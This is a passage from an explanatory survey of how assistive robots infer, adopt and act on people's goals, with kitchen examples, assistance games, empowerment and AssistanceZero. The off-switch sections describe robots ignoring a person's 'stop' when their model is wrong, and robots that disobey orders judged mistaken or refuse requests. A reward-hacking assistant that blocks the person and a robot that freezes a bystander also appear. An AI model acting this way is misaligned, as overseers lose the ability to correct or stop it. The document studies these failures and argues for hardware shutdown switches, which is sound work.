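Philosophers disagree about whether a robot could be committed in this sense. Anna Strasser argues that the standard accounts of joint action are too strict, since young children act jointly without meeting them, and that artificial systems could count as partners under weaker conditions. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä deny that robots can bear the responsibility that goes with being a full partner. They argue that even a robot with all the right capacities would get its values from its engineers, and so would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires.

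A builder doesn't have to settle this dispute to make a robot that behaves like a committed partner. The robot can offer help when the person struggles, check with her when she stops, and warn her before it stops helping. Whether the robot itself owes her that warning is a separate question, because if it leaves a pan on the heat and goes to recharge, she will complain to the manufacturer.

### Wanting her to have tea

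Adopting a person's goal is different from copying it. If the woman wants tea and the robot copies her goal, the robot will try to get tea for itself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the same point about coffee when they introduced assistance games in 2016. To adopt her goal, the robot needs a reward function that refers to her and gives high reward when she has tea, whoever made it.

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone built a theory of cooperation on this idea, which they call *goal adoption*: one agent comes to pursue a goal because another agent has it. This matters for safety because if the woman changes her mind, the robot no longer has a reason to make tea and should stop, whereas a robot with a standing order to make tea at four o'clock has no such reason to stop.

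*Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) describes this as a problem for planning software. Most planners start from a fixed description of the goal, but a description of "helping" depends on what the other agent wants and has to change whenever that agent's goals do. A robot that adopts a person's goal is therefore relying on its current estimate of that goal. If the estimate is wrong, the robot will pursue something the person doesn't want.

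### Degrees of help

A robot that has identified a person's goal can still adopt more or less of it. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, a task consists of an action and its intended result, and a helper can do less than the task, do more, or reach the result by another route. *Redefining User Expectations* (Cantucci, Falcone and Marini, 2024) lists seven degrees of help. In the table's invented examples, the woman says "Boil some water in the pan" and is planning to make tea.

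| Degree of help | How it relates to the request | What the kitchen robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Does exactly what she asked | Boils water in the pan |
| Sub | Achieves only part of it | Fills the pan and leaves it by the hob |
| Over | Keeps her plan and goes further | Boils water in the pan and makes the tea |
| Critical | Achieves the result by a different plan | Boils water in the kettle |
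| Critical sub | Achieves part of it by a different plan | Fills the kettle and leaves it by the socket |
| Critical over | Changes the plan and goes further | Boils water in the kettle and makes the tea |
| Hyper-critical | Pursues an interest she had not considered, and neither carries out her plan nor achieves its result | Brings juice because she has had a lot of caffeine |

A robot can give literal help with a very simple model of the person, but to give critical help it needs to know why she wants the water boiled in a pan. Suppose that boiling it in the pan is worth 2 to her, while using the kettle is worth 3 if she only cares about having hot water and -1 if she had a reason for choosing the pan. If $p$ is the probability that she only cares about the hot water, the expected value of critical help is $3p - (1-p) = 4p - 1$, which is higher than the value of literal help only when $p$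 is above 0.75.

Filippo Cantucci and Falcone tried this in a virtual museum run by Nao, a small humanoid robot. In a pilot with 26 people, each visitor named a favourite artistic period, and the robot chose a tour. Eleven people got the period they had named. The other 15 got critical help, meaning a tour of a different period that the robot judged more suitable, and they were less satisfied on average. The researchers counted 73% of these 15 as positive about the robot's choice, but that includes everyone who picked the midpoint of the scale. Only seven of the 15 rated the choice above the midpoint.

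The pilot also didn't assign people to groups at random. The robot gave literal help when the museum's curators rated the requested period highly, so the two groups differed in taste as well as in the help they got. *Redefining User Expectations* describes a better test, in which 84 people each took one tour with literal help and one with critical help, in random order. On five-point scales, people rated the quality of the visit higher after critical help (3.52 against 3.17), but they rated the robot's choice as a better match for the tastes they had described after literal help (3.82 against 3.48).

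Both differences are small compared with the spread of the ratings, but they point in opposite directions. People seem to have enjoyed what they got a little more and to have been slightly less happy with the robot for choosing it. A designer would favour critical help if they measured only how well the task turned out, but not if they asked whether the robot listened. The stakes in the museum were also low, since the worst outcome was a dull tour.

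### From a purpose to a drive

Castelfranchi and Falcone start from a request. Gianluca Baldassarre, Richard Duro and colleagues focus more on robots that also set their own goals and practise new skills without instruction, which researchers call open-ended learning. Such a robot may become very good at something nobody needs. Their *purpose framework* is meant to prevent this by separating three things that people ordinarily call a goal.

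- A *human purpose* is what a user or designer wants the robot to learn, do or avoid, described independently of any particular place. An example is having one to three fruits in a container.
- A *robot purpose* is the counterpart inside the machine, which earlier versions of the framework called a desire. Some robot purposes are *needs*, which the designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged. Others are *missions*, which the robot acquires from its users.
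- A *goal* is what the purpose amounts to in one setting, such as apples in a basket in one house and pears in a carrier bag in another.

The alignment problem here is to make the robot's mission match the human purpose. The framework does this with a function $f$ that links each point $m$ in the robot's mission to a point in the person's purpose. The mission then inherits the person's values:

$U_{robot}(m) = U_{human}(f(m))$

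If $f$ is right, the robot values every outcome exactly as she does. But if $f$ counts "a cup of tea on the counter" as "she has tea", the robot will stop too early whenever she is in the next room.

Grounding is a separate problem. The robot has to recognise what would fulfil the purpose in a particular kitchen, using sensors that differ from the woman's eyes and nose. It may understand that she should have a hot drink but mistake gravy for one and bring her a mug of it. In that case the alignment function is correct, but the robot's goal and hers refer to different states of the world.

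The latest version of the framework adds the problems of how the robot should choose between several purposes and how it can become competent at achieving them. The robot could rank its purposes in a strict order, so that it must fully satisfy a need such as not hurting people before it considers anything else. It could instead give each purpose a weight, which is more flexible but allows an urgent chore to outweigh a small risk to someone's fingers. A strict order therefore seems safer when people could be physically harmed.

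The framework includes formal conditions under which alignment holds, but its scenarios are hypothetical. In one, a newly bought robot has needs for company and energy but no mission yet. It seeks out smiling people during the day and recharges when its battery runs low. Because such a robot's built-in needs direct its behavior before anyone gives it a goal, they deserve as much scrutiny as its instructions.

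*From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) presents a system that turns spoken requests into missions. One language model restates the request and asks questions until the user confirms that it has understood. A built-in "alignment need" gives the robot a reason to keep asking. A second model turns the confirmed statement into a list of weighted missions. A third writes a *drive* for each mission, a formula that equals zero only when the mission is complete and rises smoothly as the robot gets further from completing it. The robot then acts to reduce its drives.

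In the kitchen, the list might contain "tea within reach" with a weight of 0.7 and "hob off" with a weight of 0.3. The first drive could be 0.7 times the distance between the cup and the woman's hand, with that distance scaled to run from 0 to 1, so the drive would be 0.35 when the cup was halfway. An engineer can read such a formula and see what is wrong with it, which in this case is that the drive would reach zero even if the cup were empty.

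The researchers tested the conversation step with three tasks: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. They wrote 15 vague requests for each task, such as "Place the apples where they belong", and made pictures of the intended result. They then compared the final statement with the intended one as vectors, where a score of 1 means the same meaning and 0 means no relation.

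This is a weak measure for a robot. "From largest to smallest" and "from smallest to largest" share all their words and would probably score as very similar, but a robot that confuses them will build a tower that falls over. The user's confirmation is a better check, but it covers only the restated request, not the missions and drives that the other two models derive from it. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues report that the process produced valid missions and behaviour in simulation and on a physical robot.

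### A reward that only the person knows

In these proposals, the robot first settles what the person wants and then pursues it. An *assistance game* leaves the question open while the robot acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues originally called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and defined it as

$M = ⟨S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{Θ, R\}, P_0, γ⟩$

$S$ is the set of states, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions available to the human and the robot. $T(s'|s,a^H,a^R)$ gives the probability of each next state after both have acted. $Θ$ is the set of things the human might want, and $R(s,a^H,a^R;θ)$ is the reward if she wants $θ$. $P_0(s_0,θ)$ gives the probability of each starting state and each $θ$, and $γ$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

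Both players see the state and each other's actions, but only the person sees $θ$. They receive the same reward, so both try to maximise

$E[Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ)]$

In the kitchen example, $θ$ is tea or soup, and the reward is high when the woman has whichever she wants. The robot gets no reward for having tea or soup itself. It therefore pursues her goal from the beginning, before it knows what that goal is, and it has a reason to find out because it can't get much reward otherwise.

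The shared reward also gives the person a reason to make her goals clear. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she acts as if nobody were learning from her. In an assistance game, she may do better by making a slightly inefficient move that shows the robot what she wants, such as pointing at the kettle before she starts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that demonstrating a task in the most efficient way is not always the best way to teach it. They also showed that the game reduces to a POMDP in which $θ$ is part of the hidden state, so POMDP algorithms can be applied to it.

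The definition assumes that there is only one person, that she knows $θ$, and that $θ$ never changes. A real person may come into the kitchen undecided and settle on soup because the robot has already got out the stock. The standard game can't represent this kind of influence, because in it her preference exists before the robot acts. In the model, a robot that nudged her towards whatever was easiest to make would look as if it had guessed her preference correctly.

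### Letting the person stop the robot

A robot that is unsure of the reward also has a reason to be *corrigible*, that is, to let people correct or stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this in a small model called the off-switch game, in which the robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the kitchen robot is about to pour stock into a pan of water. Pouring is worth +1 if the woman wants soup (probability 0.6) and -1 if she wants the water for tea (probability 0.4). Pouring immediately has an expected value of $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision and she never makes mistakes, she lets it pour if she wants soup and stops it if she wants tea, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6.

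If she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, she allows the good action with probability $1 - e$ and the bad one with probability $e$. Waiting is then worth

$0.6(1 - e) - 0.4e = 0.6 - e$

This is more than 0.2 only when $e$ is below 0.4. At $e = 0.1$, waiting is worth 0.5, so the robot should wait. At $e = 0.5$, waiting is worth 0.1, so the robot does better by ignoring her.

The threshold of 0.4 is also how often the robot would be wrong if it acted by itself. If the action has a probability $p$ of being good, with $p$ at least one half, and the person errs with probability $e$, then acting is worth $2p - 1$ and waiting is worth $p - e$. Waiting is better when $e < 1 - p$, so a robot that becomes 90% sure should wait only for someone who errs less than 10% of the time. The robot has less reason to defer as it learns, which is fine if its confidence is justified.

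The kind of mistake matters too. If the woman never blocks a good action but always approves bad ones, waiting is worth 0.2, the same as acting, so an inattentive supervisor who approves everything does neither harm nor good in this example. If she sometimes blocks good actions but never approves bad ones, waiting beats acting until she blocks two thirds of the good ones.

If the bad outcome is instead hot stock over her hand, worth -10, acting without her approval is worth $0.6 - 4 = -3.4$, so the robot should never do it. Waiting for her decision is worth $0.6 - 4.6e$, which is better than switching off only if $e$ is below about 0.13. If she is less reliable than that, the robot should leave the stock alone even if she tells it to pour.

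Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2017 that if people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that infers those preferences can do better than one that obeys every order literally. If a woman has asked for the kettle on fifty mornings and today mumbles "pan", she probably misspoke, and a robot that obeys her will probably bring the wrong thing. A robot that acts on her preferences would sometimes refuse her orders, which sounds like the opposite of corrigibility.

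But the result depends on the robot's model. When Milli and colleagues left out a feature the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often. They suggested watching how a robot responds to its first few orders, because it has almost no other evidence at that stage and should nearly always obey. A robot that disobeys these early orders probably has a faulty model. They advised that robots use some judgment but err on the side of obedience.

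Ryan Carey took the objection further in 2018. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it thinks the person's decision carries information about the reward. It can lose that incentive if its model of the reward is wrong. Suppose the designer left tea off the list of goals. The robot now gives soup a probability of 1, so it values acting at 1, although the real value is still only 0.2. It values waiting at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the probability that the person makes a mistake. If it thinks she ever makes mistakes, it won't wait, and when she shouts "stop" it will conclude that she has made one.

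This is a serious problem, because people need an off switch most when the robot's model is wrong. Designers can make it less likely by having the robot reserve some probability for goals they haven't thought of, but they can't be sure it's enough. Carey argued for shutdown mechanisms that work under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of the system is correct. For a kitchen robot, that could be a switch that cuts power to the arm whatever the software has inferred. The off-switch argument is a good reason to keep a robot uncertain about what people want, but the robot still needs such a switch.

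### Giving people options instead of guessing

Another way to avoid acting on a wrong goal is not to infer one. Yuqing Du and colleagues (a different group from the makers of CHAIC) proposed in 2020 that a robot should increase a person's *empowerment*, which measures how much her actions affect what happens next. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, write the version that these assistants use as

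$E^H(s) = I(A_{0:H-1}; S_H | S_0 = s)$

Here $A_{0:H-1}$ is what the person does over the next $H$ steps and $S_H$ is the state she ends up in. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one variable by knowing the other.

Suppose the woman is equally likely to go for the kettle, the pan or the fridge, or to stay where she is. If each choice leads to a different state, her empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block the way to the kettle, trying to reach it leaves her where she started, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment will move the boxes without finding out whether she wants tea or soup.

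Du and colleagues found that this approach avoided some of the mistakes goal inference made when the goal was ambiguous or missing from the robot's list. They also tested an approximation that needed less computation with people steering a simulated lander. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues introduced a way to estimate empowerment in larger problems and tested it with simulated partners.

One drawback is that the robot values a clear path to the broom cupboard as much as one to the kettle, and will never hand the person a cup of tea just because she seems to want one. Another is that the formula uses the person's actual habits. If she went for the kettle every time, her choices would carry no information and her empowerment would be zero, however clear the kitchen was. The original definition avoids this by taking the maximum over all the ways she could choose, but it is harder to compute.

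Yang and colleagues raise a different objection: other people may lose the options that the user gains. They built small gridworlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant learned either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. For each of the assistant's abilities, they generated 100 layouts and counted how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

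| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses when it maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander loses when it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Goal inference did no better than empowerment in any row, and much worse in the last two, so the objection applies to single-user assistance in general. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the goal-inferring version did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment version already modeled the bystander as moving at random and had less reason to intervene.

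Other harms were less direct. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed to reach that corner.

These percentages don't show how much the bystanders lost, because the definition counts any drop. The comparison with a random assistant is also a little odd, because a random assistant that can freeze people will presumably freeze the bystander now and then, so the baseline for the bottom row is lower. And the simulated bystanders never adapted, whereas a real one would push back or complain.

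One remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached their goals. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of a set of 110 layouts, a much higher rate than in the main experiment, so these layouts were probably not typical.

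### When goals conflict

Adding up two people's empowerment with equal weights is a moral decision, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. Rewards raise the same difficulty. Suppose moving the delivery boxes into the hall is worth 3 to the woman in the kitchen and $-2$ to her brother, because they would block his wheelchair. If the robot gives her a weight of $w$ and him a weight of $1-w$, moving the boxes is worth $3w - 2(1-w) = 5w - 2$. It should move them if $w$ is above 0.4 and leave them if $w$ is lower.

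The robot can't learn $w$ by watching either of them, or even learn whether her 3 and his 2 are on the same scale. Under the Boltzmann rule, a person who cares twice as much looks just like one who chooses more consistently, so a robot that compared the inferred numbers directly would tend to favour whoever chooses most consistently. The household has to agree on a rule instead, perhaps that the robot never blocks anyone's way without asking them.

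A robot sometimes serves the goals of someone who isn't in the room. The museum robot's critical help served the visitors' tastes but also the curators, because the curators' ratings of each artistic period helped decide which tour it chose. Visitors' and curators' interests mostly coincide in a museum, but a kitchen robot's user and its maker might have different interests if the maker also sells groceries. A person who gets something other than what she asked for can't tell from the result whose goal the robot has adopted. Explaining the choice would help. The museum robot explained its choices in the pilot, but only three of the people who had received critical help chose to rate their tour again afterwards. Two raised their ratings, which is too little evidence to draw a conclusion from.

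A person's stated wish can also conflict with her own interest. If the woman asks for tea from the left cupboard because she doesn't know it has moved, the robot can get it from its new place and tell her. The choice is harder if she asks for the salt that her doctor has told her to avoid. In an assistance game, $θ$ includes the doctor's advice only if it matters to her, in which case the request may be a lapse. If she has weighed the advice and decided she would rather enjoy her soup, $θ$ favours the salt. She would use the same words in either case, so the robot can't tell which is true from the request alone.

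A robot giving hyper-critical help would refuse in both cases. A more defensible default is to mention the doctor's advice once and then hand her the salt. Either of them may be wrong about her interests, and if the robot refuses, she also loses the choice. This argument is weaker when the danger is immediate or falls on someone else.

A person may also agree in advance to get less help than she later asks for. *Developing Computational Models of Social Assistance to Guide Socially Assistive Robots* (2019) holds that a robot has to work towards the same goal as its user, but that a tutoring robot should not complete the task for a learner who gets stuck. The learner wants the answer now, but she signed up to learn to find it herself. The woman could similarly ask her kitchen robot not to hand her the salt even if she tells it to. The robot would then need a rule for what to do when she says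 she has changed her mind, and she should probably set that rule at the same time.

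## Deciding when to act, ask or wait

A robot can start helping a person before it is sure of their goal, but it has to decide how much to do. In the invented kitchen example, the robot estimates a probability of 0.69 that the woman is making soup, after taking her shoulder into account. It could get out the stock, ask her what she is making, or keep watching. The best choice depends on how sure it is, how much harm a mistake would do and how much a question would bother her.

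### The act-or-ask threshold

Suppose the right help is worth +1 to her, the wrong help is worth -2 and no help is worth 0. A question costs 0.4 because it interrupts her, but the robot can then give the right help, so asking is worth 0.6 overall. If the robot acts on a guess that has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected value is

$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$

Acting is worth more than 0.6 only when $p$ is above 0.87. At 0.69, it is worth only 0.07, so the robot should ask. If the robot had assumed that she could reach the high shelf, it would have given soup a probability of 0.89 and got out the stock without asking. So a mistake about her shoulder can also keep the robot from asking the question that would have exposed the mistake.

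More generally, if wrong help does $L$ units of harm and a question does $c$, acting is better than asking when $p > 1 - c/(1+L)$. If $c$ is more than 1, asking is worse than doing nothing, so the robot has to choose between acting and waiting.

| Situation | Cost of wrong help | Cost of asking | Act if $p$ is above | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary morning | 2 | 0.4 | 0.87 | Ask |
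| She is happy to chat | 2 | 0.1 | 0.97 | Ask |
| A mistake could scald her | 10 | 0.4 | 0.96 | Ask |
| She is on the phone | 2 | 1.2 | 0.67 | Wait |

Her answers may also be unreliable. If the robot mishears one answer in ten, asking is worth only $0.9 - 0.2 - 0.4 = 0.3$, and the threshold for acting falls to 0.77. Poor hearing therefore makes the robot act on a guess more often instead of asking, which is a good reason to fix its hearing first.

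These figures assume that she wants help with whatever she is doing. Görür, Rosman and colleagues (2017) argue in *Toward Integrating Theory of Mind into Adaptive Decision-Making of Social Robots* that a robot can infer someone's goal correctly and still be unwelcome. A person may want an object but not trust the robot to pick it up. If the kitchen robot is 95% sure about the soup but estimates only an 80% chance that she wants help, its help has a 76% chance of being welcome. That is below the threshold, so it should ask.

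In one design, the robot tracks whether each thing the person might be doing is in progress, in need of help or abandoned. If she refuses an offer of help but carries on, the robot concludes that she wants to do it herself. If she refuses and is doing something unrelated, it concludes that it misidentified her goal. Each refusal counts as a penalty, so the robot has to be very sure before it offers help. The program was tested only on synthetic sequences generated by the same model, where it recovered the correct state 94% of the time. This shows that the program is consistent, but not that it can infer what real people are doing.

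### Why the full problem is hard

The calculation above gave waiting a value of zero, but a robot can learn what the woman is making by watching her while it waits. If her next move is certain to show this, and the delay reduces the value of waiting by only 0.2, then waiting is worth 0.8 and the robot shouldn't ask. If she is standing still because she is waiting for the robot, it will learn nothing. The value of waiting depends on what she will do next, which depends on her goal and on what the robot does. The same is true of every later step.

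This makes the robot's problem a POMDP in which her goal is the hidden part. Alan Fern and colleagues proposed a model of this kind in 2014 and called it a "hidden-goal MDP". The robot chooses actions to maximize the total reward it expects over the rest of the task, including the reward it will gain later by knowing more.

In this model, the woman is part of the environment and follows the human model, rather than being a second player who makes plans about the robot. Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that an assistance game reduces to the same kind of problem once the person's way of acting is fixed. A robot that solves this problem, called an *assistance POMDP*, will act, ask or wait at the right moments without a separate rule for asking.

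Robots can rarely solve this problem exactly. If the woman and the robot each have three possible actions at every step, there are $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible histories after ten steps, and the robot may hold a different posterior after each of them. In a real kitchen, they would have far more than three actions to choose from, so working robots have to approximate the solution.

### Acting well for several goals at once

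A common shortcut is *hindsight optimisation*. The robot assumes that it will learn the person's goal immediately after its next action, and chooses

$a^* = \arg\max_a Σ_g P(g) Q(a,g)$

Here $Q(a,g)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and then helping with full knowledge that the goal is $g$. The robot can compute this value separately for each goal, which is much easier than planning for every posterior it might hold. As with BALI, the robot can favour an action that suits several goals, such as filling a jug with water when the woman might want tea or soup.

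The weakness is that the robot never accepts a loss to get information. Suppose the delay reduces the value of helping one step later to 0.9. The robot expects to learn the goal without asking, so it values waiting at 0.9 and asking at 0.6, and it will never ask. If the jug is already full and the woman is waiting to see what the robot does, they could both stand there indefinitely.

*Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* (Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues, 2016) tested this shortcut with a two-armed robot called HERB. Four boxes stood on a table between the robot and a person. The person tied a ribbon around each box and the robot stamped it, and they got in each other's way if they worked on the same box. The robot tracked the person's hand and estimated which box the hand was heading for by comparing its route so far with the most direct route to each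 box. The robot then moved towards a box that the person was unlikely to want, and adjusted its movement as the estimate changed.

Each of the 28 participants also worked with two other versions of the robot. One stamped the boxes in a random order fixed in advance. The other waited until it was 50% confident about the person's box, chose a different one, and did not check again. The table leaves out two people who didn't follow the instructions.

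| | Fixed order | Predict once, then act | Hindsight optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Time the robot needed | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Time until both had finished | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |

For the distance measurements, a collision meant that the person's hand and the robot's came within 8 centimetres, which is closer to a near miss than to an injury. Avoiding all of these is a clear benefit, but the robot that did so was slower because it kept changing course. People spent less time idle with it than with the fixed-order robot (0.46 seconds against 1.62), but the study found no significant difference between it and the robot that predicted once.

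People gave lower ratings after a collision, but their ratings of the three robots didn't differ significantly once Pellegrinelli and colleagues controlled for collisions. The hindsight robot used a different program to plan its arm movements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its reasoning about goals.

The researchers thought it was acceptable for the robot never to seek information, because they assumed that people's movements don't depend on the robot's. That assumption is roughly true when two people's jobs are separate, but less so when the robot is helping. Even in this study, people sometimes stopped and waited for the robot to finish with a box.

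### Planning when the goals cannot be listed

Hindsight optimisation needs a value for every goal, which is manageable with four boxes but not when someone is building a house. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the person sees a blueprint of the house, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The person and the assistant both gain a point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either does so incorrectly. The assistant can move, place or break a block, or do nothing. It can't ask questions, so it has to act on partial knowledge and watch how the person responds.

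Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which a network improves by trial and error without planning ahead. Early in training, the assistant placed most blocks incorrectly, so it learned to build almost nothing. It did slightly better when it earned points only for its own blocks. But they warn that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more points by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

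Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network takes in everything that the person and the assistant have done so far and produces four outputs, which engineers call *heads*:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action that the assistant might take.
- The value head estimates how much reward the pair will earn from this point on.
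- The goal head gives, for every position in the building area, the probability of each type of block in the finished house.
- The human-action head gives the probability of each thing the person might do next.

The assistant uses these in a tree search. It starts with an action that the policy head favours, uses the human-action head to simulate the person's next move, and uses the goal head to estimate the reward. It repeats this for several moves, then uses the value head to estimate the reward from later ones. After simulating many sequences, it takes the action that the search favours. The assistant has to predict the person's moves and the rewards because both depend on a blueprint it can't see, whereas AlphaZero can work out what each move does from the rules of chess.

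To train the network, the researchers ran many games with a simulated builder and adjusted the four heads to reduce a single total error:

$L = λ_1 D(π_{search}, π) + λ_2 (V - G)^2 - λ_3 \log p(θ|h) - λ_4 \log p(a^H|h) + λ_5 D(p(θ|h), p_{old}(θ|h))$

The first term trains the policy head to match the search's choices, where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The second trains the value head $V$ to match the reward $G$ that the pair actually received. The next two train the network to give a high probability to the true house $θ$ and to the person's real next action $a^H$, given the history $h$. The last term keeps the goal head close to its earlier predictions, because without this term it fitted too closely to the most recent houses.

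The assistant was tested with a simulated builder that imitated real players, in 1,000 episodes with houses that were not used in training.

| | Builder's actions | House completed | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder alone | 200 | 70.8% | none |
| Best PPO assistant | 191 | 74.1% | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |

Once trained, AssistanceZero did just as well with the search switched off and the policy head choosing actions alone. So the search helped mainly by training the policy head, and a robot trained this way might not need long to compute each move.

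### Which simulated person to train with

The assistant learns to help whoever it trains with, so the choice of simulated builder matters. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders. Two learned to earn as much reward as possible, and one of these approximates the Boltzmann rule. Three learned to imitate five people recorded over 18 sessions. The other three used piKL, which adds a tree search to the imitation model so that the builder works towards the house while still acting like a person.

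Each model's score measures how poorly it predicted what real people did. The score is the average of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the person's actual move, so lower is better. The table shows both reward-seeking models and the best version of each of the other two types.

| Simulated builder | Prediction error | House built alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
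| Reward-seeking, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The reward-seeking builders were far too fast and predicted people badly. The imitation builder predicted single moves best, but its small errors added up and it fell well behind real people. The piKL builder predicted moves almost as well, worked at about the right speed, and generally produced the best assistants, so choosing a model by prediction accuracy alone would have been a mistake.

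The assistant reduced the piKL builder's actions from 245 to 179. The researchers also tested it with real people. Each person built the same house five times, once for practice and then alone and with three different assistants in random order. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human player and 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation.

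The imitation assistant was a fairly weak baseline. It was trained to predict 10,000 simulated games, but it had only about nine recorded sessions from which to learn how a human assistant behaves. More recordings might have narrowed the gap.

The study took place in Minecraft, with no physical robot. Participants were impressed that the assistant learned from corrections. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. Acting first and learning from corrections is a good way to resolve uncertainty when a wrong block loses one point and is quick to remove, but a poor way when the action can't be undone, such as adding salt to someone's soup.

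### Reading an action as a message

The person who broke that block may have been both fixing the wall and showing the assistant how high it should be. Many robots consider only the first purpose, because they interpret actions *literally*, as if the person were working alone. A robot that interprets actions *pragmatically* assumes the person chose them partly to inform the robot.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a small example to show that literal reading can leave a person with no way to get what they want. A person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

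Let $b$ be the probability that the robot gives to the wide shape beforehand. The person wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this, while someone working alone on the tall shape would do it half of the time. By Bayes' rule, the robot's new probability for the wide shape is

$b/(b + (1-b)/2) = 2b/(1+b)$

If $b$ is 0.25, this comes to 0.40. The robot still rates the tall shape as more likely, so it puts its block on top and finishes the wrong shape. If the person had put the third block on top, the robot would have given the tall shape a probability of 1. Whenever $b$ is below one third, neither move gets the person the wide shape.

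The limit of $2b/(1+b)$ already assumes that the person never makes a mistake, so the robot can't fix this by trusting the person's competence more. The problem arises because the side block is a good first step towards both shapes.

A pragmatic robot overcomes the limit by simulating how the person would choose if they had a literal robot in mind. This imagined robot is somewhat random, so it usually, but not always, places the block it rates highest. If each correct block is worth 1, each wrong one is worth -1, $b$ is 0.25, and the imagined robot follows the Boltzmann rule with $β = 1$, the person can expect the following rewards.

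| Person's block | If they want the wide shape | If they want the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| On top | -0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to put the block on top, because doing so makes the imagined robot less likely to get the last block wrong. Putting the block at the side is better only for someone who wants the wide shape. A pragmatic robot that sees a block at the side can therefore conclude that the person wants the wide shape, whatever it believed before.

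This works under conditions that a designer would have to check:

- Each goal must have its own best action, which isn't also the best action for another goal. With two possible actions, the person can signal at most two goals.
- Signalling must cost nothing. Here, starting the tall shape from the top is as good as starting it from the side. If the top block were harder to place, the person would have to give up some reward to be understood.
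- The person has to choose consistently enough. With the same formulas, one side block raises the probability of the wide shape to 0.40 if the person's $β$ is 1, to 0.55 if it is 2, and to 0.86 if it is 5.
- The robot must know the full list of goals, and the person must know what the robot believed at the start.

The third condition becomes much harder to meet if the imagined literal robot almost always acts on its best guess ($β = 10$ instead of 1). Someone who wants the tall shape then gains less than 0.04 by putting the block on top. Few people would notice such a small advantage, let alone base a signal on it.

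When the conditions hold, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the person and robot do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Finding the strategy also takes little computation. They call the resulting robot corrigible because the person can steer it to either shape. This is a narrower property than the person being able to stop it. Their evidence is proofs and calculations, so it doesn't show whether real builders would choose the blocks the theory predicts.

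Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan had questioned that kind of assumption in 2019. A pragmatic robot, which looks for signals, may do worse than a literal one if the person isn't sending any. In the block example, suppose one person in four wants the wide shape and nobody is signalling. Half of those who want the tall shape will start at the side, and the pragmatic robot will misread them and build the wrong shape 37.5% of the time. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is wrong only 25% of the time. With these numbers, the pragmatic robot does better only if more than a third of people signal.

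Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, which gives them more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. The argument is persuasive for someone who uses the robot every day and can learn that a side block means the wide shape, but less so for a visitor, who may signal something to the robot without knowing it.

A robot can consider more than one reading at once. If it thinks half of people signal, a side block raises the probability of the wide shape from 0.25 to 0.57, which is enough to stop the robot from confidently building the tall one. In a kitchen, a robot this uncertain would also have good reason to ask.

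### Getting the person to show their goal

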